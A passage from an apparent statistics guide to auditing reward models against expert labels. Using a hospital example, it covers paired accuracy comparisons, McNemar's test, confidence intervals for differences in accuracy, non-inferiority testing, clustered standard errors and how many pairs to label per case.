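The hospital's audit had the same weakness. With 300 labels and a limit of 25%, a reward model can make at most 62 errors and still pass, and A made 66. If A's true error rate is 22%, it had about a one in three chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken about 1,250 labels, or about 190 if the limit were 30%. The hospital could have calculated all of this from a rough guess at A's error rate before asking the physicians for any labels.

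## Comparing two reward models on the same labelled pairs

The hospital wants to know whether chance could explain A's 6-point lead over B. Both models scored the same pairs, so the hospital can compare them pair by pair, which is much more precise than comparing two separate accuracies.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

The 95% Wald intervals for A (73.3% to 82.7%) and B (66.9% to 77.1%) overlap, but requiring them to separate is too strict a test for a difference in accuracy. They separate only when the lead exceeds $1.96 \times (\text{SE}_A + \text{SE}_B)$, which is 9.8 points here. This threshold is too high because a single audit is unlikely to greatly overestimate A's accuracy and greatly underestimate B's. Even a test that ignores the fact that both models were scored on the same pairs requires a lead of only 6.9 points. When the two standard errors are equal, requiring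 the intervals to separate amounts to testing at the 0.6% level instead of the 5% level.

Bars of one standard error mislead in the opposite direction. Such bars for A and B do not overlap, yet a test that ignores the shared pairs gives a p-value of 0.09. (The p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large, in either direction, if the models were equally accurate.) *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* gives a Wilson interval for each model's accuracy and warns against treating overlap as a formal comparison.

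Separate intervals also leave out how often the two models are right on the same pairs. In this audit, both were right on 195 pairs and both were wrong on 45. Let $b$ be the 39 pairs on which only A is right and $c$ the 21 on which only B is right. A's accuracy is $(195 + b)/n$ and B's is $(195 + c)/n$, so the difference is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{39 - 21}{300} = 6 \text{ points}$$

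Both models were right on the same 195 pairs and wrong on the same 45. If the physicians reversed their verdict on any of these 240 pairs, both accuracies would change by the same amount and the difference would stay at 6 points. Only the 60 discordant pairs, on which the models prefer different responses, give evidence about which model is better. The other 240 show only how rarely the models disagree.

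The same two accuracies, 78% and 72%, with the same confidence interval for each model, can therefore provide very different evidence of a difference between the models. If B had never been right where A was wrong, all 18 discordant pairs would favour A, which would be very unlikely if the models were equally accurate. At the other extreme, if the models had never been wrong together, there would be 150 discordant pairs, split 84 to 66 in A's favour, and the p-value would be about 0.14.

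### The standard error of a paired difference

Miller gives two standard errors for a difference. The unpaired one combines the standard errors of the separate accuracies:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

For the hospital, this standard error is 3.53 points. Dividing the 6-point lead by it gives $z = 6/3.53 = 1.70$, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.9 to 12.9 points. The unpaired formula is correct when the models judged different random samples of pairs. It is also a common fallback when a publication gives only the two accuracies.

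For the paired standard error, Miller subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question and treats the differences as a single sample. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the difference $D$ on a pair is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the true difference in accuracy, $\delta$. Its square is 1 on every discordant pair and 0 on every other pair, so the mean of $D^2$ is the discordance rate, $\psi$. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which gives

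$$\text{Var}(D) = \psi - \delta^2, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\psi - \delta^2}{n}}$$

The hospital's discordance rate is 60/300, or 20%, so the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.20 - 0.0036)/300}$, or 2.56 points. This gives a $z$ of 2.34 and a p-value of 0.02, so the lead is now statistically significant, although the labels and accuracies are the same as before. The interval runs from 1.0 to 11.0 points.

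Pairing helps because the models tend to find the same pairs difficult. If their errors were unrelated, models with these accuracies would disagree on about 38% of pairs, and the paired formula would give the unpaired answer. Miller's equivalent formula shows the role of the correlation $r$ between the two models' scores:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

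Here $r$ is 0.48, which reduces the variance by 47%. To get the same precision from separate samples, the hospital would need about 570 labelled pairs for each model, or 1,140 in all. Miller asks researchers to publish the correlation and the paired standard error alongside the difference, because readers cannot calculate them from the two accuracies alone. The paired standard error is still the correct one when the correlation is negative, although it is then larger than the unpaired one, as Bowyer and colleagues note.

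These calculations treat the 300 pairs as independent, but the pairs come from only 100 prompts. If the shared prompts raise the variance of the difference by more than about 43%, $z$ falls below 1.96 and the lead is no longer significant.

### McNemar's test

Card and colleagues call McNemar's test the standard test for two classifiers on the same items. It uses only the discordant pairs. If A and B are equally accurate, each discordant pair is as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin. The exact version calculates the probability that 60 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 39 to 21:

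$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

For the hospital, $p$ is 0.027. The approximate version replaces the coin tosses with a normal distribution:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{18}{\sqrt{60}} = 2.32$$

This gives a p-value of 0.020. The test statistic differs slightly from the 2.34 above because McNemar's test calculates the variance under the null hypothesis, where $\delta$ is zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the paired standard error, the approximate test and the bootstrap give essentially the same answer when there are enough discordant items. The bootstrap must keep both models' verdicts on an item together when it resamples.

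Textbooks traditionally recommend the approximate test for large samples and the exact test for small ones. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact test is needlessly cautious. Its p-values move in jumps, as the Clopper–Pearson limits do. With 60 discordant pairs, a 39–21 split gives 0.027 and a 38–22 split gives 0.052, so a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of only 2.7%. The mid-p version is less cautious because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.020 for 39–21 and 0.040 for 38–22.

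Fagerland and colleagues calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size, accuracy and association between the paired outcomes, with 10 to 100 matched pairs. They also estimated how many pairs each version needs for 80% power when the true difference is 25 points, averaged over 15 settings:

| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | Pairs for 80% power | p-value for the hospital |
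|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 4.30% | 5.37% | 42 | 0.020 |
| Approximate, with continuity correction | 1.90% | 3.57% | 50 | 0.028 |
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | 49 | 0.027 |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | 43 | 0.020 |

The continuity correction subtracts one from the gap between $b$ and $c$ to approximate the exact test, and has the same weakness. The averages heavily weight accuracies near 0% and 100%, where all versions of the test are more conservative, so false-positive rates in ordinary audits are probably closer to 5%.

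The choice of test version can change whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level, even with more than 100 pairs. Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed a study of 161 myeloma patients in which 16 had a complete response only after a further course of therapy and 6 only before it. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.053, the approximate test 0.033 and the mid-p test 0.035.

For most audits, mid-p is the best default. It has nearly the power of the approximate test, and its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in these calculations. The approximate test is adequate when there are many discordant pairs. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses it for 20 or more discordant pairs and mid-p for fewer. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test, but it is still defensible when an auditor has promised a false-positive rate of at most 5%, which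 mid-p does not guarantee. A more complicated exact test, which also uses the concordant pairs, gives the same guarantee with more power but needs specialised software.

Neither the exact test nor the mid-p version can detect a difference when there are very few discordant pairs. Even if all of them favour A, the exact test needs at least six for a p-value below 0.05, and mid-p needs at least five. If the models disagree on only four of the 50 pairs in an audit, neither test can give a significant result, however the experts label those pairs.

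### How large the gap might be

The hospital needs a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, because the size of A's lead may matter a great deal and a p-value of 0.02 could come from a lead of 1 point or 11. The obvious choice is the Wald interval, $\hat\delta \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}_{\text{paired}}$, but it has the same faults in small samples as the Wald interval for one accuracy. If the models agree on all 20 pairs in a sample, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only zero, even though 20 pairs are too few to prove that the models are equally accurate.

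Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, collect the formulas for a dozen or so alternatives. Newcombe's interval starts from the two Wilson intervals and allows for the correlation between the models. If A's Wilson interval runs from $l_A$ to $u_A$ and B's from $l_B$ to $u_B$, the lower end for the difference is

$$\hat\delta - \sqrt{(\hat p_A - l_A)^2 - 2r(\hat p_A - l_A)(u_B - \hat p_B) + (u_B - \hat p_B)^2}$$

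The upper end adds a similar square root, using $u_A$ and $l_B$. Bonett and Price's interval is easier to compute by hand. It adds one imaginary pair to each discordant count, which increases $n$ by two, and then applies the Wald formula.

Tango's interval extends the idea behind Wilson's from one accuracy to a difference. It keeps every candidate difference $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\frac{|b - c - n\delta|}{\sqrt{n\left(2\tilde p + \delta(1 - \delta)\right)}} \le 1.96$$

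Here $\tilde p$ is the best estimate of the share of pairs on which only B is right, assuming the true difference is $\delta$. The two ends of the interval have no simple formula, so software has to search for them.

The table shows the four methods' results, in percentage points, for the hospital's audit and two invented audits of 20 pairs each. In the middle column, A is right on 17 pairs and B on 12, and the seven discordant pairs split 6 to 1 in A's favor. In the last column, both models are right on the same 16 pairs.

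| Method | 39–21 split, 300 pairs | 6–1 split, 20 pairs | No discordant pairs, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.0 to 11.0 | 1.5 to 48.5 | 0 to 0 |
| Newcombe | 1.0 to 11.0 | 0.6 to 46.3 | −9.7 to 9.7 |
| Bonett–Price | 0.9 to 11.0 | −2.3 to 47.7 | −12.6 to 12.6 |
| Tango | 1.0 to 11.2 | −1.1 to 48.8 | −16.1 to 16.1 |

With 300 pairs, the choice of method hardly matters. In the middle column, the Wald and Newcombe intervals exclude zero, although the p-value is 0.06 from the approximate McNemar test, 0.07 from the mid-p version and 0.125 from the exact test. In the last column, Newcombe's interval is too narrow. If A were right and B wrong on 10% of all pairs, and the reverse never happened, a sample of 20 pairs would contain no disagreements 12% of the time. A 10-point lead therefore cannot be ruled out from this audit.

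Tango's interval also has the advantage of agreeing with the approximate McNemar test, which is useful in a report that gives both. Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* that the interval comes from the same statistic as a test that reduces to McNemar's when the null hypothesis is a difference of zero. Tango's 95% interval therefore excludes zero exactly when the approximate McNemar test is significant at the 5% level.

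The simulation studies that Erdoğan and Gülhan review differ on which interval is best. Several favour Tango's, including Tango's own study and one by Wenzel and Zapf on diagnostic tests. Bonett and Price preferred a different adjustment of the Wald interval, and another study found Newcombe's and Tango's intervals rather wide in small samples. Tango's interval is a good default for a small expert audit, because an interval that is slightly too wide is better than one that can collapse to zero width. The ratesci guide *Paired contrasts* documents R functions for paired intervals and tests.

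Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian alternative. Their software draws 10,000 combinations of accuracies for A and B and a correlation, treating every value as equally plausible beforehand. For each combination, it calculates the probabilities of the four joint outcomes (both right, only A right, only B right, both wrong), then weights the combination by how probable it makes the observed counts. It resamples the combinations according to these weights and reports the middle 95% of the differences in accuracy. The same samples give the probability that A is more accurate than B, which is about 99% in the hospital's audit.

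In simulations with 3 to 100 questions, these Bayesian intervals had close to their stated coverage, while Wald and bootstrap intervals had less than theirs in the smaller datasets. Bowyer and colleagues did not include Newcombe's or Tango's method, so the comparison does not show that the Bayesian method beats either. They also spread the simulated correlations evenly from −1 to 1. Two competent reward models will usually have a positive correlation, so the simulation understates how much an auditor gains from pairing.

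### What Wang measured over many pairs of models

The paired standard error depends on the discordance rate, which published results seldom include. Wang, a researcher at Meta, looked for a way to predict it by comparing language models on the same questions, with more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. For most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was close to the variance of one model's own score:

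$$\text{Var}(A - B) \approx \text{Var}(A) = p(1 - p)$$

By this rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of either accuracy. For two equally accurate models, the unpaired variance is twice as large, so the rule implies that pairing typically halves the variance, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' results. Wang's example is HumanEval, which has 164 questions. For two models near 50% accuracy, a lead must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and about 8 points in a typical paired one.

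Wang explains the pattern with a simple model of question difficulty, in which each question has its own probability $u$ of a correct answer. Both language models share this probability and answer independently given $u$, so the difference between their scores on that question has variance $2u(1-u)$. If $u$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, most questions are either very easy or very hard, and the average of $2u(1-u)$ is exactly $p(1-p)$. This distribution fitted the observed spread of difficulties well.

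In the hospital's audit, the variance of the paired difference is 0.196, which is between A's variance of 0.172 and B's of 0.202. This agrees with the rule but isn't evidence for it, because the audit is a made-up example. Wang tested only benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong, and did not study reward models or adjust for clustered questions.

Reward models may break the rule in either direction. Many share a base model or much of their training data, so they make the same mistakes more often than two separately built language models would. Suppose two versions of one reward model are each 80% accurate and disagree on 6% of pairs. With 300 pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 1.4 percentage points, but under the rule it would be 2.3. An auditor relying on the rule could dismiss a real improvement as noise. Wang expects less paired noise between similar models,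 and found two outliers on a software-engineering benchmark. Both were results from SWE-Fixer, a system that had applied a deterministic filter instead of generating new answers.

The opposite failure is more dangerous because it makes intervals too narrow. Wang found that models' errors looked nearly independent when the models were close to random guessing on multiple-choice questions. If two reward models are each 55% accurate on 300 very hard pairs and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 4.1 points instead of the predicted 2.9.

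Wang also found that randomness in the language models' answers usually contributed more to the paired variance than the choice of questions did. In those cases, averaging several answers per question could make a comparison much more precise. Rerunning a reward model that always gives the same answer the same score does not improve precision.

The rule is most useful for judging someone else's published accuracies. An auditor who can run both reward models should instead count their disagreements, which requires no expert labels.

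### Showing that one model is not much worse

To show that B is non-inferior to A, the hospital has to reject the null hypothesis $\theta \le -m$, where $\theta$ is B's true accuracy minus A's and $m$ is the margin, here 3 points. The test statistic measures how far the observed difference lies above that boundary:

$$z = \frac{\hat\theta + m}{\text{SE}_m}$$

Hengelbrock and colleagues describe the standard version, Nam's test, which calculates the standard error $\text{SE}_m$ assuming the true difference is exactly $-m$. At a margin of zero, it becomes the approximate McNemar test. Their motivating example, a German stroke study, has the same structure as the hospital's audit. Each patient receives both a telemedicine ward round and an on-site one on the same day, and the researchers want to show that the telemedicine assessments are correct nearly as often as the on-site ones.

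The auditor can calculate Tango's interval and check whether its lower end is above $-m$. With a 95% interval, the risk of wrongly accepting a model whose true difference is exactly $-m$ is about 2.5%. For B minus A, the interval runs from −11.2 to −1.0 points, so B fails at a margin of 3 points. It would pass only if the hospital could tolerate a loss of more than 11.2 points.

Two other invented reward models, C and D, are each exactly as accurate as A on the 300 pairs. C disagrees with A on 12 pairs, split 6 to 6, and D disagrees with A on 60, split 30 to 30. McNemar's exact p-value is 1 in both cases, but Tango's interval is −2.6 to 2.6 points for C and −5.2 to 5.2 for D. The audit therefore supports the claim that C is non-inferior to A at a margin of 3 points, but it does not rule out that D is 5 points worse.

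Equivalence is a stricter claim, that the two accuracies differ by less than $m$ in either direction. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against each boundary, and claim equivalence only if both reject. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, this amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-m$ and $m$. Equivalence suits a hospital that wants to use two models interchangeably. If the hospital only wants to replace A with a cheaper model, it has no reason to reject a candidate for being more accurate than A.

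In a large audit, a model can also be significantly worse and still non-inferior. If B's interval ran from −2.5 to −0.5 points, B would almost certainly be less accurate than A, but by less than the hospital's margin.

A reward model may return no verdict on some pairs, for instance because a response is too long for it. Nam's test and Tango's interval use only pairs that both models judged. Hengelbrock and colleagues propose a regression method that also uses the remaining pairs, and in their simulations it had more power when verdicts were missing. Their method assumes that whether a verdict is missing is unrelated to whether it would have been correct. A reward model that returns no verdict on long responses might well have judged them badly, so the hospital should also report the result with every missing verdict counted as an error.

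## When several pairs share a prompt, a response or a source

If a reward model misjudges one of the hospital's pairs because of its prompt, it may well misjudge the other two pairs from that prompt. Statisticians call these related pairs a cluster. The accuracy estimate is still sound, but a naive standard error, which treats the pairs as independent, is usually too small.

### How test sets create related pairs

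Language models generate responses easily, so evaluators often collect several for each prompt. Four responses give six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. If a reward model ranks the best three responses correctly but gives the worst one the highest score, it gets three of the six pairs wrong because of a single bad score. If the expert ranked the four responses once, all six labels also come from that one ranking.

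*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately reuses prompts and responses across pairs. Each prompt has one good and one bad response, each in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine pairs, and each version appears in three of them. This design shows how much style influences a reward model. Skywork-Reward, among the best models tested, averaged 70.1% overall but only 46.6% when the bad response had the more elaborate style. For measuring how well a model judges substance, however, the nine pairs mostly repeat one comparison between two answers.

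The counts in *RM-Bench* add up to 1,327 prompts, consistent with the 1.33k reported in *AdaJudge* (2026), which uses the benchmark. At nine pairs per prompt, that makes 11,943 pairs. For a reward model with 70% accuracy on them, the naive standard error is 0.42 points. If all nine pairs from a prompt always had the same outcome, there would be only 1,327 independent results and the standard error would be 1.26 points. Some prompts are also related. The 228 coding prompts come from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 programming problems, each in six languages, so some problems must appear more than once.

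The part of Frick and colleagues' Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark with checkable answers has a similar structure. It has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and for every prompt the researchers drew five pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, for a total of 12,775. If only four of the 32 responses are correct, at least one must appear in more than one pair. Four language models wrote the responses, and the researchers drew each language model's prompts separately from the same five question sets. The same question can therefore appear with several language models, so it is safer to group the pairs by question.

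In an expert audit, several prompts may also share a source. A physician who has just read a long patient record might judge pairs about the diagnosis, the dosage and the follow-up. If the record is unusual, a reward model may do badly on all of them. The cluster is then the patient, and an audit with 100 prompts from 25 patients has 25 clusters. In general, an auditor should group pairs at the highest level at which the audit drew its material independently. (Verdicts from the same expert can also be related, whichever prompts they concern.)

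### Adding up the verdicts prompt by prompt

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. His formula takes the naive standard error and adds a term for every two pairs in the same cluster:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{naive}}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if the reward model is right on pair $i$ of cluster $c$ and 0 if it is wrong, and $\bar s$ is its overall accuracy. Each product is positive when the model is right on both pairs or wrong on both, and negative when it is right on only one. If outcomes within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

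For right-or-wrong verdicts, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

In other words, take each verdict's distance from the average, add these up within each cluster, square the totals and add the squares. Suppose a reward model judges 12 pairs from three prompts and gets nine right, so its accuracy is 75%. Each right verdict is 0.25 above the average and each wrong one is 0.75 below it:

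| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Total distance from average | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 6, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{6}/12$, or 20.4 points. The naive one is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/12}$, or 12.5 points.

To compare two models, Miller applies the same sum to the paired differences. Within a prompt, these add up to A's net score, which is the number of pairs only A got right minus the number only B got right. Suppose the hospital's 60 discordant pairs fall on the 100 prompts like this, with no prompt that has discordant pairs in both directions:

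| A's net score | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 3 | 6 | 18 | 56 | 13 | 4 |

The average net score is 0.18. The squared differences between each prompt's net score and 0.18 add up to 94.8, so the clustered standard error of A's lead is $\sqrt{94.8}/300$, or 3.24 points, compared with 2.56 for the naive paired standard error. A's lead of 6 points now has a $z$ of 1.85 instead of 2.34 and a p-value of 0.06, so it is no longer significant at the 5% level. Its 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 12.4 points.

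McNemar's test needs the same correction. In the approximate version, the auditor replaces the number of discordant pairs under the square root with the sum of squared net scores, which is 98 here. This gives a $z$ of 1.82 instead of 2.32. If no prompt had more than one discordant pair, the correction would not change $z$.

### The design effect

An auditor who is still planning has no verdicts to add up, but can estimate the effect of clustering from the number of pairs per prompt, $m$, and the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. This correlation is 0 if outcomes within a prompt are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows what happens to Miller's sum when every two items in a cluster have the same covariance. Each of the $n$ pairs has $m - 1$ others in its cluster, so the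 sum has $n(m-1)$ terms. If a single verdict has variance $\sigma^2$, each term is $\rho\sigma^2$ on average:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. With three pairs per prompt and a $\rho$ of 0.3, it is 1.6. The net scores in the table imply a $\rho$ of almost exactly 0.3, so multiplying the hospital's naive standard error by $\sqrt{1.6}$ gives 3.24 points, the same as the full sum. A's lead is no longer significant once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.22.

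The effective sample size is the number of pairs divided by the design effect. The hospital's 300 pairs carry about as much information on A's lead as 188 independent ones. If A's own verdicts also have a $\rho$ of 0.3, the auditor can use 188 instead of 300 in the Wilson formula. The interval for A's accuracy then widens from 73.0%–82.3% to 71.5%–83.3%, and the upper limit on its error rate rises from 27.0% to 28.5%. The number of labels needed for certification grows by a factor equal to the design effect, so the plan that needed 179 independent labels to certify an error rate below 10% would need about 290 at three per prompt.

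Miller measured the effect of clustering for Anthropic's language models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. The last column below is a rough $\rho$, calculated by squaring the ratio and using the average cluster size:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Implied ρ |
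|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.3 |

Cluster size matters as much as the correlation. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, so its design effect is more than 9, and its 9,622 questions are equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. The figure for DROP probably overstates $\rho$, because unequal clusters raise the variance more than equal ones of the same average size. For unequal clusters, $m$ in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by $n$. Mandujano Reyes simulated 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions and found average ratios of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 as the clustering grew stronger.

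All of these figures concern a single model's score, and none come from reward models. The $\rho$ for a difference between two models may well be smaller. A confusing prompt that lowers both models' accuracy equally doesn't change the difference, so this $\rho$ depends on whether A's advantage is concentrated in particular prompts. The hospital therefore has to calculate a separate $\rho$ for the paired differences rather than use the one for A's accuracy.

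Clustering can even reduce the variance. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style, and guessed independently when the styles matched, would get three pairs right and three wrong on every *RM-Bench* prompt. Only the other three could vary, so the variance of its accuracy would be a third of the naive figure. Miller's formula handles this case unchanged because it adds up all the correlations in the data. It also works when pairs that share a response are more closely related than other pairs from the same prompt.

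### When there are only a few prompts

The clustered formula can also understate uncertainty when there are few prompts. If the nine right verdicts in the 12-pair example had been spread evenly, three to a prompt, the deviations from mean accuracy would sum to zero within each prompt. The clustered standard error would then be zero, even though three prompts are far too few to show that accuracy doesn't differ between prompts.

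Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data with five questions per cluster and 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters. Accuracy varied from cluster to cluster around the model's overall accuracy. Clustered intervals had too little coverage in the smaller datasets, and so did intervals that ignored the clusters, including Wilson's. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian interval that allowed for clusters had the right coverage at every size.

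Part of the shortfall in coverage would occur even if cluster averages followed a normal distribution. Nominal 95% intervals would then have coverage of about 60% with 2 clusters, 87% with 6, 93% with 20 and 94% with 60. The formula underestimates the variance because it measures each cluster's distance from the sample average, which is pulled towards those clusters. It also uses the multiplier 1.96 as if the variance were known.

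The simulation was a harder test than this, because its data were right-or-wrong verdicts and its clusters were strongly correlated. In the distribution Bowyer and colleagues used, $\rho$ averages about 0.6, twice the hospital's figure. The simulation also included true accuracies near 0% and 100%, where intervals of this kind perform worst. The risk of an unreliable interval is much smaller for an audit with 100 prompts than for one with 10.

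The simplest correction is to multiply the variance by $C/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of clusters, and to replace 1.96 with the multiplier from a t-distribution with $C - 1$ degrees of freedom. Together these changes widen the interval by about 58% with 5 prompts, 22% with 10, 10% with 20 and 2% with 100. In the example with three prompts, the corrected standard error is 25 points and the multiplier is 4.3, so the interval extends 108 points either side of 75% and covers every possible accuracy. The correction leaves a standard error of zero unchanged, and it is only approximate when the data are not normal.

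Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts. For the hospital, each resample draws 100 prompts with replacement, keeps all three pairs and both models' verdicts for each, and recalculates A's lead. The standard deviation of the lead over many resamples is again about 3.24 points. Resampling the 300 pairs individually would break up the clusters and give 2.56. The cluster bootstrap is useful for complicated statistics that have no standard-error formula, but it doesn't solve the problem of having few clusters. Three prompts allow only ten different resamples, and Bowyer and colleagues included a clustered bootstrap among the methods they found inadequate.

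Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method uses a hierarchical model to estimate the overall accuracy and the variation between prompts together. Each prompt's accuracy comes from a Beta distribution centred on the overall accuracy, and a parameter $d$ sets how widely the prompts scatter, with $\rho = 1/(1+d)$. The software, about a dozen lines of Python, fits the model by the same weighted resampling as in the paired method, but the weights depend on the number of correct verdicts on each prompt. In the simulation with clusters, as in the one without, the prior matched the distribution that generated the data, which favours the method. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than those from the large-sample formulas. The method covers only one model's accuracy, and their separate method for paired comparisons assumes independent questions.

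To compare models, Mandujano Reyes proposes a mixed-effects model, a regression in which each cluster and each question shifts the scores by a random amount. On weakly clustered right-or-wrong data, the software sometimes estimated the variation between clusters as zero, so the clustering had no effect on the results. In a comparison of language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects, a regression with shifts for subjects but not for questions gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference between models, because it lost the benefit of pairing. Adding the question shifts reduced the standard error to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the ordinary paired formula.

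That agreement also reveals a limitation. The model shifts every language model's score by the same amount within a subject, so the shifts cancel out of any difference, and it can't account for a lead that varies from subject to subject. Applied to the hospital's audit, it would return roughly the naive 2.56 points unless the auditor added another random shift for each combination of reward model and prompt.

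With 50 or more prompts, Miller's formula with the t correction is accurate enough for most purposes. With fewer than about 20, it is safer to use the hierarchical model for a single accuracy, or to label one pair per prompt and use the Wilson interval and McNemar's test. Labeling one pair per prompt is also the simplest design for certifying a maximum error rate, because the exact binomial calculations then hold without adjustment, as long as the prompts are unrelated.

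### How many pairs to label for each case

Collecting only one pair per prompt is wasteful if an expert has to study a long case first. Once a physician has spent eight minutes on a patient's record, comparing a second pair of responses for the same patient takes only a few more minutes, but it provides less new information than a pair for a new patient would.

Let $c_1$ be the cost of reading a case and $c_2$ the cost of judging a pair. A budget $B$ pays for $B/(c_1 + mc_2)$ cases with $m$ pairs each. Putting this into the variance formula gives

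$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{B} \cdot \frac{(c_1 + mc_2)(1 + (m-1)\rho)}{m}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the value with the smallest variance:

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If a case takes 8 minutes to read, a pair takes 4 minutes to judge and $\rho$ is 0.3, the best $m$ is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.7/0.3}$, or 2.2, so the auditor should label about two pairs per case. At these costs, the hospital's audit took 2,000 minutes of physicians' time. The same time could have bought any of these designs:

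| Pairs per case | Cases | Pairs | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 | 166 | 1.0 | 166 |
| 2 | 125 | 250 | 1.3 | 192 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 4 | 83 | 332 | 1.9 | 175 |
| 6 | 62 | 372 | 2.5 | 149 |

The hospital's choice of three pairs per case was almost as good as two. Six pairs per case would have given the least information, despite producing the most labels. The amount of information changes little near the optimum, so the auditor needs only a rough estimate of $\rho$. The best number of pairs per case is about four if $\rho$ is 0.1 and between one and two if it is 0.5. When in doubt, using fewer pairs on more cases is better, because it also helps avoid the problems of having few clusters. If prompts take no time to read, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one pair per prompt.

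The formula assumes that $\rho$ stays the same as $m$ grows. That is more plausible if every pair uses fresh responses, which cost almost nothing compared with a physician's time. Two pairs built from three responses share one, which probably raises the correlation between them.

### Testing one reward model or the method that trained it

The hospital wants to know whether the finished reward model A is better than B, so it only needs to allow for the choice of prompts and pairs. A researcher might use the same audit to argue that A's training method is better than B's, which is a claim about all the reward models the two methods could produce. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of some parameters. A different seed produces a somewhat different reward model, so one model from each method is not enough to tell how much of A's lead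 is due to luck in training.

For the main comparison in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 reward models, one for each combination of five training objectives, four kinds of preference label and three seeds. They tested every model on the same 22,561 pairs, which came from 12,554 prompts after merging those that differed only in details such as capital letters and spacing. With the standard Bradley–Terry objective and ordinary labels, the three seeds gave accuracies of 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6%. The standard deviation of these accuracies is about 0.3 points, roughly the same as the naive standard error from the choice of pairs.

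Lin and colleagues used a crossed bootstrap with 50,000 resamples to account for variation in both prompts and seeds. Each resample draws prompts and seeds separately, both with replacement, and combines every drawn seed with every drawn prompt. All reward models in a resample use the same drawn prompts, which preserves the pairing. Where the researchers compared the two approaches, resampling both prompts and seeds gave wider intervals than resampling prompts alone.

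Seeds can also change the direction of a result. One experiment tested whether shuffling soft labels (labels that express a degree of preference) among similar training pairs made the reward model less sensitive to edits in length and tone. With one of the five objectives, the effect was +0.02 and +0.03 for two seeds and −0.10 for the third. The crossed interval, which also allowed for multiple comparisons, ran from −0.10 to +0.04.

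Lin and colleagues averaged the results within each prompt and then gave every prompt equal weight. This can change the accuracy when prompts have different numbers of pairs. For the three Bradley–Terry models above, it lowered the accuracy by almost a point compared with weighting every pair equally. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, so an auditor with unequal clusters should choose the weighting before looking at the results.

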